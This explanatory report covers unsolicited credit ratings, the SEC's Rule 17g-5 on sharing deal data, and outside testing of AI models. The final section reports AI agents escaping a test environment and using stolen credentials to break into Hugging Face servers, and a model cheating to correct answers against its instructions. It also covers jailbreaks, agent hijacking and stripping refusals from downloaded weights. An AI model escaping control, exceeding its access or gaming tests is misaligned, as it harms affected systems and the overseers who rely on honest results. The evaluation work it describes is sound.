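μ(high, success) = μαq ÷ [μαq + (1 − μ)αq] = μ.

If the project fails, the reputation becomes

μ(high, failure) = μα(1 − q) ÷ [μα(1 − q) + (1 − μ)(α(1 − q) + (1 − α)p)].

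Of the 60 good firms, 12 fail through bad luck. Among the firms that fail, an honest agency would have given high grades only to those 12, while an opportunistic one would also have given them to 20 bad firms. The agency's reputation falls to 12 ÷ (12 + 32), or 0.27.

Even after a failure, investors cannot be sure that the agency inflated the grade. Fulghieri and colleagues show that some inflation therefore always remains in the model. If opportunistic agencies never inflated grades, investors would blame every failure on bad luck, so an agency could inflate a grade without harming its reputation.

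### What the threat adds to the fee

The agency charges a share γ of the difference between what the firm is worth with a high grade, after paying for the project, and what it would be worth if it refused:

fee = γ × [V(high) − I − V(refuse)].

If the agency cannot publish unsolicited ratings, a firm that refuses to pay remains unrated. Investors can't tell it from a firm that has no project yet, so it still has some value. Suppose this value is $0.2 million. The fee is then half of $0.51 million, or about $0.26 million.

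If the agency can publish a low grade without being paid, a firm that refuses to pay is worth nothing, because investors conclude that its project is bad and won't fund it. The fee rises to half of $0.71 million, or about $0.36 million. The firm pays the extra $0.1 million because refusing has become worse, not because the high grade is more informative than before.

This answers Spatt's puzzle. Firms would have less reason to pay for a rating if free ratings were as good as paid ones, but the prospect of a low free rating gives them more reason to pay. Ahmed (2011) also explained unsolicited ratings as a pricing strategy, but in that model they raise fees by leaving companies that remain unrated worse off.

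### Why the agency would carry out the threat

In game theory, a threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the interest of whoever makes it. An agency gains nothing directly by publishing a low grade after a firm has refused to pay, since the fee is already lost, but it does gain reputation.

An honest agency publishes low grades for all 40 bad firms in the example. An opportunistic one publishes them for only 20, because it has sold high grades to the other 20. After a low unsolicited grade, the chance that the agency is honest is therefore 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or 0.67. To investors, the agency appears to have turned down a fee it could have earned by inflating the grade.

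The alternatives are less attractive. In this version of the model, publishing nothing leaves the agency's reputation at 0.5, and a free high grade is assumed to do the same. In the second period, an agency with a reputation of 0.67 can charge a highly rated firm $0.32 million, compared with $0.25 million at 0.5.

An opportunistic agency would therefore publish the low grade even if it knew that the firm was good. Investors could not detect this, because the firm would never raise the money to prove the grade wrong. Fulghieri and colleagues add that the threat would remain credible even if firms with low grades could find some funding, because investors would attribute such a firm's success to luck.

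### Why good firms do not receive the low grade

A good firm that pays $0.36 million for a high grade keeps the other $0.36 million of its gain. If the firm refuses and the agency punishes it, it keeps nothing, so it pays. The agency has no reason to set a fee so high that good firms would rather risk punishment.

In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, the threat against good firms is "latent" because they all buy high grades. Some bad firms buy high grades too. The only firms with unsolicited grades are bad ones whose grades the agency chose not to inflate, and they deserve their low grades. Unsolicited grades are therefore lower than solicited ones but not biased downward.

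This matters for the studies that compared defaults at the same grade. Suppose that, of 1,000 firms with projects, 600 are good. Researchers would find that every firm with a low unsolicited grade had earned it, and would reject the punishment hypothesis in favour of self-selection. Yet the threat would have made each of the 600 good firms pay an extra $0.1 million, or $60 million in total.

Data that show no bias therefore neither rule out coercion nor support it. Fulghieri and colleagues even wrote in an October 2011 draft that the punishment and self-selection hypotheses "complement each other". Gibert, however, can explain low but accurate unsolicited grades with an agency that always tells the truth and threatens nobody.

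Researchers could distinguish between these explanations better by studying fees than by studying grades. In this model, an agency charges more when it can publish unsolicited ratings, so researchers could compare what it charged similar issuers before and after it started or stopped publishing them. They would have to account for other reasons fees change, and agencies seldom publish what individual issuers pay.

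The American ban on coercive practices would do little against a latent threat, because firms can work out for themselves what would happen if they refused.

### When unsolicited ratings tighten or loosen standards

Fulghieri and colleagues find that the threat can make an opportunistic agency either more or less willing to sell high grades to bad firms. It raises fees, which strengthens the incentive to sell those grades, but unsolicited ratings also make honesty more rewarding.

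An opportunistic agency that faces a bad firm compares the fee it could earn today with the later fees it would lose through a damaged reputation. It inflates just often enough for the two to balance. Dividing both sides by γ, the balance when the agency can publish only solicited ratings is

V(high) − I − V(unrated) = β × [V₂(silence) − V₂(failure)].

Here β is the chance that a firm has a project in a given period. V₂ is the value of a highly rated firm in the second period, which depends on the reputation that the agency has earned by publishing nothing or by backing a failure. When the agency can also publish unsolicited ratings, the balance is

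V(high) − I = β × [V₂(low grade) − V₂(failure)].

The left side has grown by V(unrated), the value a firm used to keep by refusing, which makes inflation more tempting. The right side has grown by β × [V₂(low grade) − V₂(silence)], because a published low grade is better evidence of the agency's restraint than silence, which may mean only that no firm had a project. Standards become stricter if the right side has grown more than the left, and looser if it has grown less.

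The agency's share γ affects the outcome by changing the value of an unrated firm, which comes entirely from what the firm might earn on a future project. If the agency will take most of those earnings, an unrated firm has little to lose from the threat, so the reputational reward dominates and standards become stricter. If the agency's share is small, an unrated firm has more to lose, and standards can become looser.

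Solving the two equations shows the size of the effect. Keep the values in the example, but let the agency choose how often to inflate. Suppose that nine firms in ten have a project, that the agency would discover nearly every bad firm even without a request, and, for now, that good firms always accept its offers. An opportunistic agency then gives high grades to this share of bad firms:

| Agency's share of the value (γ) | Solicited ratings only | Unsolicited ratings allowed |
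|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 91% |

The loosening in this example is tiny and disappears once the agency's share passes about a tenth. Other values could give a larger effect, but the example is not evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely.

Each inflated grade lets a bad firm spend $1 million on a project that returns nothing. At a share of 0.5, unsolicited ratings prevent about six such projects for every 100 bad firms that an opportunistic agency grades, which saves about $6 million. Social welfare in the model is the total return on projects minus their cost. Higher fees do not reduce it, because they only move money from firms to the agency. An issuer that has paid under pressure is unlikely to see this as an improvement, even if fewer bad projects receive funding.

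Unsolicited ratings can also reduce inflation by discouraging bad firms from requesting ratings. A bad firm that requests a rating reveals itself to the agency, and will receive a low grade if the agency doesn't offer it a high one. Suppose half of the bad firms stay quiet and the agency discovers 30 per cent of those. It then knows of 65 per cent of bad firms instead of all. If it offers high grades to half of those, about 33 per cent of bad firms receive one, down from 50 per cent.

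Rating inflation rises when successful projects pay more, with or without unsolicited ratings, because a larger return raises today's fee by more than it raises the future fees at risk. If returns are highest in a boom, agencies will be most lenient then, and more of the firms they rate highly will fail afterwards.

### A firm that trusts the agency may refuse to pay

The numbers in the example illustrate the formulas, but the threat would not work with them because a good firm would do better to refuse to pay. An honest agency would still give the firm a high grade, which could be worth up to $1 million after the cost of the project. If the agency's reputation is 0.5, refusing is worth up to $0.5 million on average, more than the $0.36 million the firm keeps by paying.

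If the other values stay the same, a good firm is sure to pay only when the agency's reputation is below about 0.31. Fulghieri and colleagues prove their result under stricter conditions, which here would require a reputation of at most 0.1 and a share of good projects below one half. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the threat may also work outside them. But it works best for an agency that firms already expect to behave badly.

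This also weakens the favourable welfare result, which requires the agency to take a large share of the gain. If the agency takes 90 per cent, a good firm has little to lose by refusing, and the same sufficient condition then allows a reputation of only 0.02. The proof of the unfavourable result has a different problem, because it assumes that nearly all projects are good, while the condition for the threat assumes that most are bad.

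The threat also depends on what investors would think of an agency that gave a high grade for free. They never see this in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they would believe, and the model assumes that the agency's reputation would stay the same. Investors could reasonably think better of the agency, because an honest one gives high grades to good firms that refuse to pay and an opportunistic one does not. If a free high grade improved the agency's reputation more than a low one, an opportunistic agency would prefer to publish the high grade, and good firms could refuse to pay without fearing a low one.

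The model also requires investors to think better of an agency for issuing low unsolicited ratings. They do so because they know that good firms always pay for a rating, so they never suspect retaliation. After a public accusation like Hannover Re's, some investors might see a low unsolicited rating as retaliation, which would make it less useful for building the agency's reputation.

### One agency, no shopping and impatient firms

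The model has a single agency. Fulghieri and colleagues say they need to assume only that the agency has some market power, since an agency with no profits to protect would have no reason to care about its reputation. But a second agency could weaken the threat as well as reduce the first one's profits, because a good firm could refuse the first agency and show investors a high grade from the second. If that grade kept the firm's value at $0.4 million despite a low unsolicited grade from the first agency, the first agency could charge only about $0.16 million, less than in the example without any threat.

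A second opinion would also help investors recognise a punitive rating, because they might wonder why one agency gave a low grade to a firm that another had examined and rated highly. This protection is incomplete. Hannover Re's shares fell despite high ratings from two other agencies.

Competition may affect the welfare result too. Fulghieri and colleagues suggest that γ could depend on competitive pressure. If so, more competition would lower γ and make looser standards more likely. A model with one agency can't settle this, because competition would also change what happens to a firm that refuses.

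The model excludes rating shopping by design, so unsolicited ratings cannot expose low grades that issuers hide from investors. It may therefore understate the benefits of unsolicited ratings in markets where shopping is common. It may also understate rating inflation, because firms in the model cannot turn to another agency when the first offers a low grade.

Firms in the model care about the current market value of their shares. Fulghieri and colleagues called this assumption "not critical" in a December 2012 draft but "crucial" in the published version. In both versions, firms may also care about long-term profit, provided that current share value matters enough to them. A company that has to sell bonds next month can't wait years for its record to prove the agency wrong. The agency has less power over a company with spare cash or a bank willing to lend, which can more easily refuse to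 pay for a rating.

The agency in the model can also publish a low "unsolicited" grade for a firm that requested a rating, opened its books, and refused the low grade it was offered. Agencies did not normally do this. According to Smith and Walter, Moody's did not publish the grade of an applicant that cancelled. Under such a policy, a firm could escape the threat by applying and then refusing the grade, so the threat would work only against firms that had never applied.

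### How well the prediction fits real ratings

The model predicts that every favourable rating is solicited. Fulghieri and colleagues report that in Poon's data on international issuers, 68 per cent of speculative-grade ratings were unsolicited, which fits the model's general pattern. But only 55 per cent of investment-grade ratings were solicited, so agencies had given good grades to many issuers that did not ask for them.

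The model fits governments even less well. Fulghieri and colleagues suggest that the gain in reputation may explain why agencies rate governments without payment. In their model, however, only low unsolicited ratings bring that gain, and the unsolicited ratings of governments tend to be high. An agency may still benefit from showing that it can rate governments accurately, but that is a different argument from the model's.

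Bannier and colleagues found low default rates among banks with unsolicited ratings, which conflicts with the prediction that such ratings are unbiased. The low rates suggest that agencies either rated these banks cautiously or actually punished them, and neither would happen if punishment remained only a threat.

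## The SEC rule that opened deal data to raters nobody hired (2008–2026)

A rater that hasn't been hired can still rate a listed company from its published accounts. Until 2010 it could rarely rate a mortgage-backed security, because the deal's arranger held the loan data and showed them only to the raters it had hired. An SEC rule, 17g-5(a)(3), opened these data to other registered raters so that they could publish unsolicited ratings. Three trade groups that want to repeal the requirement say they know of no such rating in the 15 years since.

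### What an outsider could not see

The arranger may be the issuer, the sponsor that assembled the loans or the underwriter that sells the securities. It knows the size of each loan, the value of each property and the terms that determine which investors absorb losses first. A new pool has no annual reports for an outsider to study.

Averages are a poor substitute for data on individual loans. Suppose two pools each contain 5,000 mortgages, and the average loan in both equals 75 per cent of the home's value. Every loan in the first pool is at 75 per cent, while the second pool has half its loans at 55 per cent and half at 95. A rater that knows only the average can't tell the pools apart, but if house prices fall by a tenth, half the borrowers in the second pool will owe more than their homes are worth, and nobody in the first will.

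In its December 2009 release adopting the rule, the SEC explained that structured deals often had ratings from only one or two agencies, which the arranger had hired. It thought these agencies were under more pressure than those rating ordinary companies, because some arrangers repeatedly brought them deals.

The SEC expected competing ratings to expose hired raters that had favoured a client, and it thought the risk of exposure would help raters resist pressure from clients. It also expected competing ratings to limit rating shopping.

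The first version of the rule, from June 2008, would have let academics as well as rating agencies analyse deals while the hired rater was still at work. Most commenters objected or raised practical and legal questions, particularly about making the information public. The SEC therefore gave access only to registered raters. This protected confidential data but shut out people who had no hope of earning fees from arrangers and so no reason to please them.

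Some raters predicted that the narrower rule would backfire. Japan Credit Rating Agency thought non-hired raters would use the data to offer arrangers flattering preliminary grades and win their business. Moody's warned that arrangers would look for whichever rater demanded the least information. The SEC accepted that a non-hired rater might be too generous to win future work. It replied that new disclosures of past ratings would let investors compare raters' performance, and that raters funded by subscribers were not seeking fees from arrangers.

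### From the hired rater's list to the arranger's website

The rule, which raters had to follow from June 2010, works in five steps:

1. **Notice.** The hired rater keeps a password-protected web page that lists the structured deals it is rating for the first time. Each entry gives the type of security, the issuer, the date the rating process began and the address of the arranger's own website.
2. **Promise.** The arranger promises the hired rater in writing that it will open that website to other registered raters. The hired rater may not rate the deal without a promise on which it can reasonably rely.
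3. **Posting.** The arranger posts everything it gives the hired rater for the initial rating, at the same time as it hands it over, and marks which information is current.
4. **Updates.** After the sale, the arranger also posts whatever it gives the hired rater for monitoring the deal. Steps 3 and 4 include information from contractors such as loan servicers, so an arranger can't avoid the rule by having someone else send the data.
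5. **Certification.** A non-hired rater that wants access certifies to the SEC each year that it will use the data only to determine or monitor ratings, keep them confidential, and rate a minimum share of the deals it opens.

The SEC doesn't impose the posting duty on arrangers directly. If an arranger breaks its promises, hired raters may no longer be able to rely on them, and the arranger could lose its ratings. Several raters and others complained that this made raters police their own clients. The SEC answered that raters need not enforce the promises but could not keep trusting an arranger they knew had broken one.

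The non-hired rater gets the same documents as the hired one, but not the same chance to question the arranger. Realpoint, a subscriber-funded rater, asked the SEC to give such raters that chance, but the SEC declined to make arrangers answer them. The rule also exempts deals by non-US issuers if the hired rater can reasonably conclude that all sales will be outside the US.

### The 10 per cent condition

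A non-hired rater that opens the data on ten or more deals in a calendar year must rate at least 10 per cent of them. If it opens 26, for example, it must rate at least three. Deals that the arranger never brings to market do not count.

The SEC wanted evidence that raters were using confidential data to produce ratings. It set the threshold low because raters might open a deal and find they had no suitable method for rating it. A rater that opens 100 deals and rates only six loses access the following year, unless the SEC grants relief, and can return the year after that.

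The condition is more awkward for a rater that wants to expose inflated ratings. Suppose it studies 200 deals and concludes that the hired raters were too generous on eight. Its ratings of those eight would be the most useful to investors, but the condition requires it to rate 20. If each rating costs $50,000 to produce, the rater spends $400,000 on the eight and another $600,000 on 12 deals where it has little to add. It must also maintain the ratings, which adds some expense every year.

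DBRS, the Canadian agency that had built its business on unsolicited ratings, warned in 2009 that the threshold could deter raters from using the data. It suggested that they instead keep a record of each deal they opened. The SEC kept the threshold and promised to monitor its effect closely.

### No known rating in 15 years

On 12 November 2025 the trade groups CRE Finance Council, Mortgage Bankers Association and SIFMA asked the SEC to drop the posting requirements. In their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025), they wrote that they were "aware of no such unsolicited ratings" since the rule took effect in 2010. They also said they knew of no investor that had asked an outside rater for a competing rating of an existing deal.

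The groups represent arrangers, lenders and other firms that bear the cost of posting, so they have an interest in calling the rule useless. Their evidence also comes mainly from commercial property, while the rule covers securities backed by car loans, student loans and many other assets. They might also have missed ratings that went only to subscribers, because the SEC deliberately let raters that do not publish their grades use the data.

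Still, the groups were in a good position to know. A non-hired rater must give the arranger a copy of its annual certificate. If the rater opened ten or more deals in the previous year, the certificate states how many it opened and how many it rated. If raters had used the rule much, some of the groups' members would probably have seen it in these certificates.

The SEC's publications contain nothing to contradict the groups. The *Supporting Statement*, a 2024 review of the rule's paperwork, refers only to the "potential issuance of unsolicited ratings" and gives no example. In January 2025, SEC staff discussed how raters inform the market and mentioned their commentaries and research, but not unsolicited ratings of structured deals. These omissions are weak evidence, and the certificates would be much better. The SEC receives every certificate, so it could count the deals that non-hired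 raters opened and rated, but it does not publish the certificates.

FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*, a summary of the SEC's 2013 reports, describes the nearest thing to a counterexample: some raters had begun to comment uninvited on ratings issued by others. Such a comment can warn investors that a competitor would not have given a bond AAA. This serves part of the SEC's purpose and takes less work than a rating, because the critic does not have to produce a grade and keep it up to date. But the certificate does not let a rater open an arranger's site to write commentary, so these comments are not evidence that the data rule succeeded.

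The groups are therefore probably right, at least about published ratings of commercial mortgage deals. For other kinds of structured finance, it is safer to say that nobody has pointed to any than that there are none.

### Why raters left the data alone

The rule gives a non-hired rater data but no income. The rater must still pay analysts to model the loans and monitor the deal for years. Free riding limits what it could earn from subscribers, and the trade groups say investors have not asked for such ratings.

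Figures in the SEC staff's January 2025 report show that access to deal data made little difference to DBRS. In 2023 arrangers sold 26 US "conduit" deals, which pool mortgages on many commercial properties. Fitch and Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated all 26, Moody's and S&P rated 13 each, and DBRS rated none. DBRS had the expertise, having rated nine of the 25 deals sold the year before. It could have opened the data on all 26 and met the 10 per cent condition by rating three.

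The condition may have discouraged raters from searching widely for inflated grades, but it only weakly explains why nobody rated any deals. A rater can open the data on nine deals a year without having to rate any, and one that opens ten has to rate only one.

A shortage of time explains somewhat more. A rater that wasn't hired must spot the deal on another agency's list, decide whether to rate it, and finish before investors commit their money, without being able to question the arranger. The hired rater has been discussing the deal with the arranger from the start. But time is short only for ratings issued at the time of sale. The data stay available afterwards and the arranger must keep adding to them, so a rater could take six months over an old deal and still embarrass a competitor that had been too generous. The SEC estimated in its 2024 review that about 9,250 deals were outstanding.

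A rater risks offending arrangers both before and after the sale. The SEC has estimated that an average arranger brings out 20 new deals a year, so a rater that normally wins half of them would risk ten fees a year by publishing one harsh, unpaid grade. Only five raters were active in this market by 2024, and a typical deal had about two, so the agencies best equipped to criticise a deal were also competing to be hired for the next one.

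Egan-Jones might have been more willing to offend arrangers. It had told the SEC that open data would bring "true competition", but it has not been registered to rate asset-backed securities since 2013. In August 2026 Egan-Jones said that clients had asked it to seek registration. That suggests some demand for its opinions on these deals, though ratings ordered by clients would not be unsolicited.

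Lack of income and fear of arrangers are the most convincing explanations, and the available evidence cannot distinguish between them. Both also help explain why raters did not use the data to punish arrangers who failed to hire them, even though issuers had accused Moody's of punishing them for this in the 1990s. An arranger with 20 deals a year can take them to another rater, while a school district that sells bonds occasionally has little power over Moody's.

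Uninvited ratings thus required someone to pay for them and a rater that could withstand the arranger's displeasure, as well as access to the data. In a December 2012 report to Congress, the SEC considered changing who chooses and pays the rater. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared a system that would assign raters to structured deals, changes to the Rule 17g-5 programme, and other methods of payment. Assignment would have reduced arrangers' power to reward lenient raters. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step, and arrangers still choose and pay most raters of these deals.

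### Is equal information worth the cost?

The three trade groups' main complaint is about spoken communication. An arranger must post whatever it tells a hired rater, including what it says aloud, but legal restrictions often prevent it from recording calls. Someone then has to write up the call, and the note arguably appears too late to count as posted "at the same time". The groups say arrangers and raters therefore resort to cumbersome written exchanges, which slow the flow of information into ratings.

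Moody's had predicted in 2009 that the rule would discourage such conversations. The SEC replied that more writing would be an improvement, because analysts could refer to a document instead of their memories and inspectors could later see what a rater had known. Both effects are plausible, since written answers are easier to check but analysts may ask fewer questions by email than they would by telephone.

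One of the groups' complaints, that slower feedback from raters makes it harder to "optimize deal terms for market conditions", partly supports the rule. Some of that feedback is useful, since an arranger needs to know whether a rater will accept a new type of loan. But quick, private feedback also helps an arranger adjust a deal until it just qualifies for AAA. In February 2009 the SEC had banned raters from rating deals whose structure they had recommended, so it already regarded some of these conversations as dangerous.

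The petition contains no estimate of the cost. The SEC's 2024 review put it at 61,899 hours and $14.1 million a year for the whole industry:

| Task | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
| Posting updates on outstanding deals | $11.7 million |
| Checking whether foreign deals are exempt | $1.1 million |
| Hired raters' lists of pending deals | $0.9 million |
| Posting data on new deals | $0.3 million |
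| Due diligence forms and annual certificates | $0.1 million |

The total comes to about $3 for every $100,000 of the roughly $500 billion in structured securities that arrangers sold in 2023. The estimate is probably too low, because its largest item assumes that a junior analyst spends half an hour a month on each deal, which leaves little time for writing up calls. The SEC invited comments on its estimates in 2024 and received none.

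Equal information may be useful even if nobody publishes an unsolicited rating. Kevin Duignan, Fitch's head of structured finance, said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* that "information arbitrage has been eliminated" and that raters now knew they were all getting the same information. Before the rule, an arranger that had hired two raters could show bad news only to the one that asked for it. This benefit does not depend on giving data to raters nobody hired, so the SEC could preserve much of it with a narrower rule requiring arrangers to give every hired rater the same documents.

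The rule is harder to defend as a deterrent. A hired rater may behave better if it thinks a competitor could publish a lower grade, but after 15 years without a known example, it has little reason to expect that. The groups argue that other safeguards are enough, including the separation of analysts from sales and the publication of raters' performance. The SEC's staff still listed rating shopping among the risks in January 2025, which suggests these safeguards have not removed the original concern but does not show that the posting requirement reduces rating shopping.

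The director of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings hinted at a review of the rule in a speech to an industry conference, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*. The SEC appears to have taken no public action by December 2026 on the petition, which it lists as number 4-881. In June 2026 the entry had no link to public comments. Even if the SEC grants the petition, hired raters would still have to list their pending deals, because the groups asked it to remove only the requirements to post the data.

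## Testing AI models without the developer's help (2023–2026)

Credit raters gained access to loan data but seem never to have used it for an uninvited rating. Outsiders routinely test AI models uninvited, but their access is usually limited. How much they can learn depends on the developer, the company that builds the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Others only sell access to a model running on their own servers. A few outsiders get more access than this by agreement with the developer.

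### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What an outsider can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | A fixed copy of the model, as often as the tester likes, including with its refusals removed | How the developer's own service behaves, how the company uses the model internally |
| Paid public access | The product that customers get, filters included | What the model could do without the filters, and whether the developer has changed it since the test |
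| The developer's cooperation | Models before release, records of the model's reasoning, versions with the filters off, internal use | Whatever the developer has chosen not to show |

A tester who has a model's weights needs little cooperation from the developer, who can't see the questions, alter the model during the test or close the tester's account. However, the weights don't include every safeguard that protects the public. A model learns in training to refuse some requests, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove those refusals. The developer may also block other requests with separate filters, which are not part of the weights.

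Filters interfere with tests run through paid access. Suppose a model faces 100 hacking tasks, the filters block 40, and it solves 30 of the rest. The tester records a score of 30 per cent, but the model might have solved 50 tasks without the filters. The lower figure is the relevant one for a customer, but it is falsely reassuring to a government worried about what happens when someone gets round the filters. The terms of service for paid access may also forbid some tests.

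Some questions can't be answered without the developer's own records. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and that METR published a detailed report in late August. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but an outsider with a paid account could not have reconstructed what the agents did inside OpenAI.

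Developers also control when outsiders can test a model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The US government tests DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It compared the three models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US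 Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's paid service.

The results were bad for DeepSeek:

- On software and cybersecurity tasks, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more than DeepSeek's best.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.
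- With a common "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model out of refusing, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- One American model did work of similar quality for 35 per cent less on average.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In a personal blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware, though CAISI had not alleged any in its summary of key findings. The complaint about politics is fairer, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate and publish on Chinese models. The government had therefore picked the subject before testing began.

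The numbers could still be right, and CAISI's later work suggests it was not only looking for bad news. In May 2026 it found that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that publicly available hijacking attacks had never succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is more useful for judging uninvited testing because it compares the developer's account of its model with an outsider's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about eight months behind.

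| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

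CAISI combined such results by borrowing a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, then converts ability to a scale where each 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about three. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 solves half the time.

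CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which helps answer the objection that it chose ones on which V4 did badly. DeepSeek had no need to make such a commitment. CAISI also used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score. This rules out the crudest mistakes an outsider might make in running the model, but not subtler ones on other tests.

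Results from PortBench, CAISI's private benchmark, are harder to defend if a developer objects. CAISI keeps the test secret so that no model can have seen the answers in training, but this also stops DeepSeek from checking whether the test is fair. The wide gap on the public hacking challenges is some reassurance that CAISI's findings did not depend on PortBench alone.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI repeated the exercise with Z.ai's next model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest model with public weights, but rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8.

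The appendix shows how much an uninvited test can depend on help from other developers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers. But to compare hacking ability, it used non-public versions of the American models with their filters switched off. With the public versions, filters might have lowered the American scores and made GLM-5.2 look closer to the leaders than it was.

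When CAISI tested safeguards, it turned the American models' filters back on, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. That is also how GLM-5.2 works when someone runs it at home. The comparison is less fair to Z.ai's own hosted service, which may also have filters, and CAISI acknowledged that testing that service might give different results.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Both institutes rated it level with Opus 4.6, at least on narrow tasks. Because the two government bodies work closely together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be, but it is more than Hannover Re had when it disputed its grade.

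UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were due for release. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The overall estimate of its hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

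On that benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. In CAISI's earlier assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21 on the same benchmark, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better.

### Testers with something to sell

Private testers can disagree widely with the government. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 offers similar coding ability to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost, based on measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. PortBench scores from CAISI, the government tester, suggest that customers would find GLM-5.2 noticeably less capable. Both testers may be right about the tasks they chose, which is a reason to want several testers.

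Some testers sell products that compete with the models they test. Semgrep, a security company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent at detecting a common type of access flaw, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37 and 28 per cent. Semgrep's own product scored between 53 and 61 per cent. In a test by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Graphistry's own tool running a Claude model solved 35. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that Semgrep's pipeline used a workflow built for the purpose. Neither company had a reason to punish Z.ai, but both had a reason to choose tests that favoured their own products.

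The arrangement closest to Moody's would be a firm that sells testing to developers and also grades developers who haven't bought any. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test published by Irregular, a security firm, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but also violated its instructions. Readers of a commercial test like this one should want to know who paid for it, and whether the developer or its competitors are customers. The SEC requires credit raters to disclose who paid, but an AI tester can omit this information.

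The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies instead of models. It uses public documents and an optional questionnaire, so it has to decide how to grade missing information. If a grader treats missing evidence as a missing safeguard, a careful but secretive company gets the same mark as a careless one. One argument for doing so, similar to Zhao and colleagues' argument about firms that request no rating, is that a company with good practices has more to gain by showing them. But the grade then partly measures openness, and a company could raise it by publishing policies it already had.

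### Ten private entries, one public score

Developers can also choose what the public sees on a leaderboard run by someone else. Chatbot Arena shows users two answers from anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

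In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such scores, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, a gain of that size makes a model that would win half its contests appear to win 64 per cent. Singh and colleagues then submitted several versions to the real leaderboard and found that the practice could raise the best score even when the models were identical. Identical models' scores differ only by luck, so this is rating shopping in a pure form. Unlike in the bond market, a single rater supplied all the opinions and let the customer hide the worse ones.

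Private testing is defensible if the versions really differ, because releasing the one people like best is then ordinary product development. New votes after the release should gradually remove any luck from its score, but by then the early ranking has already received publicity.

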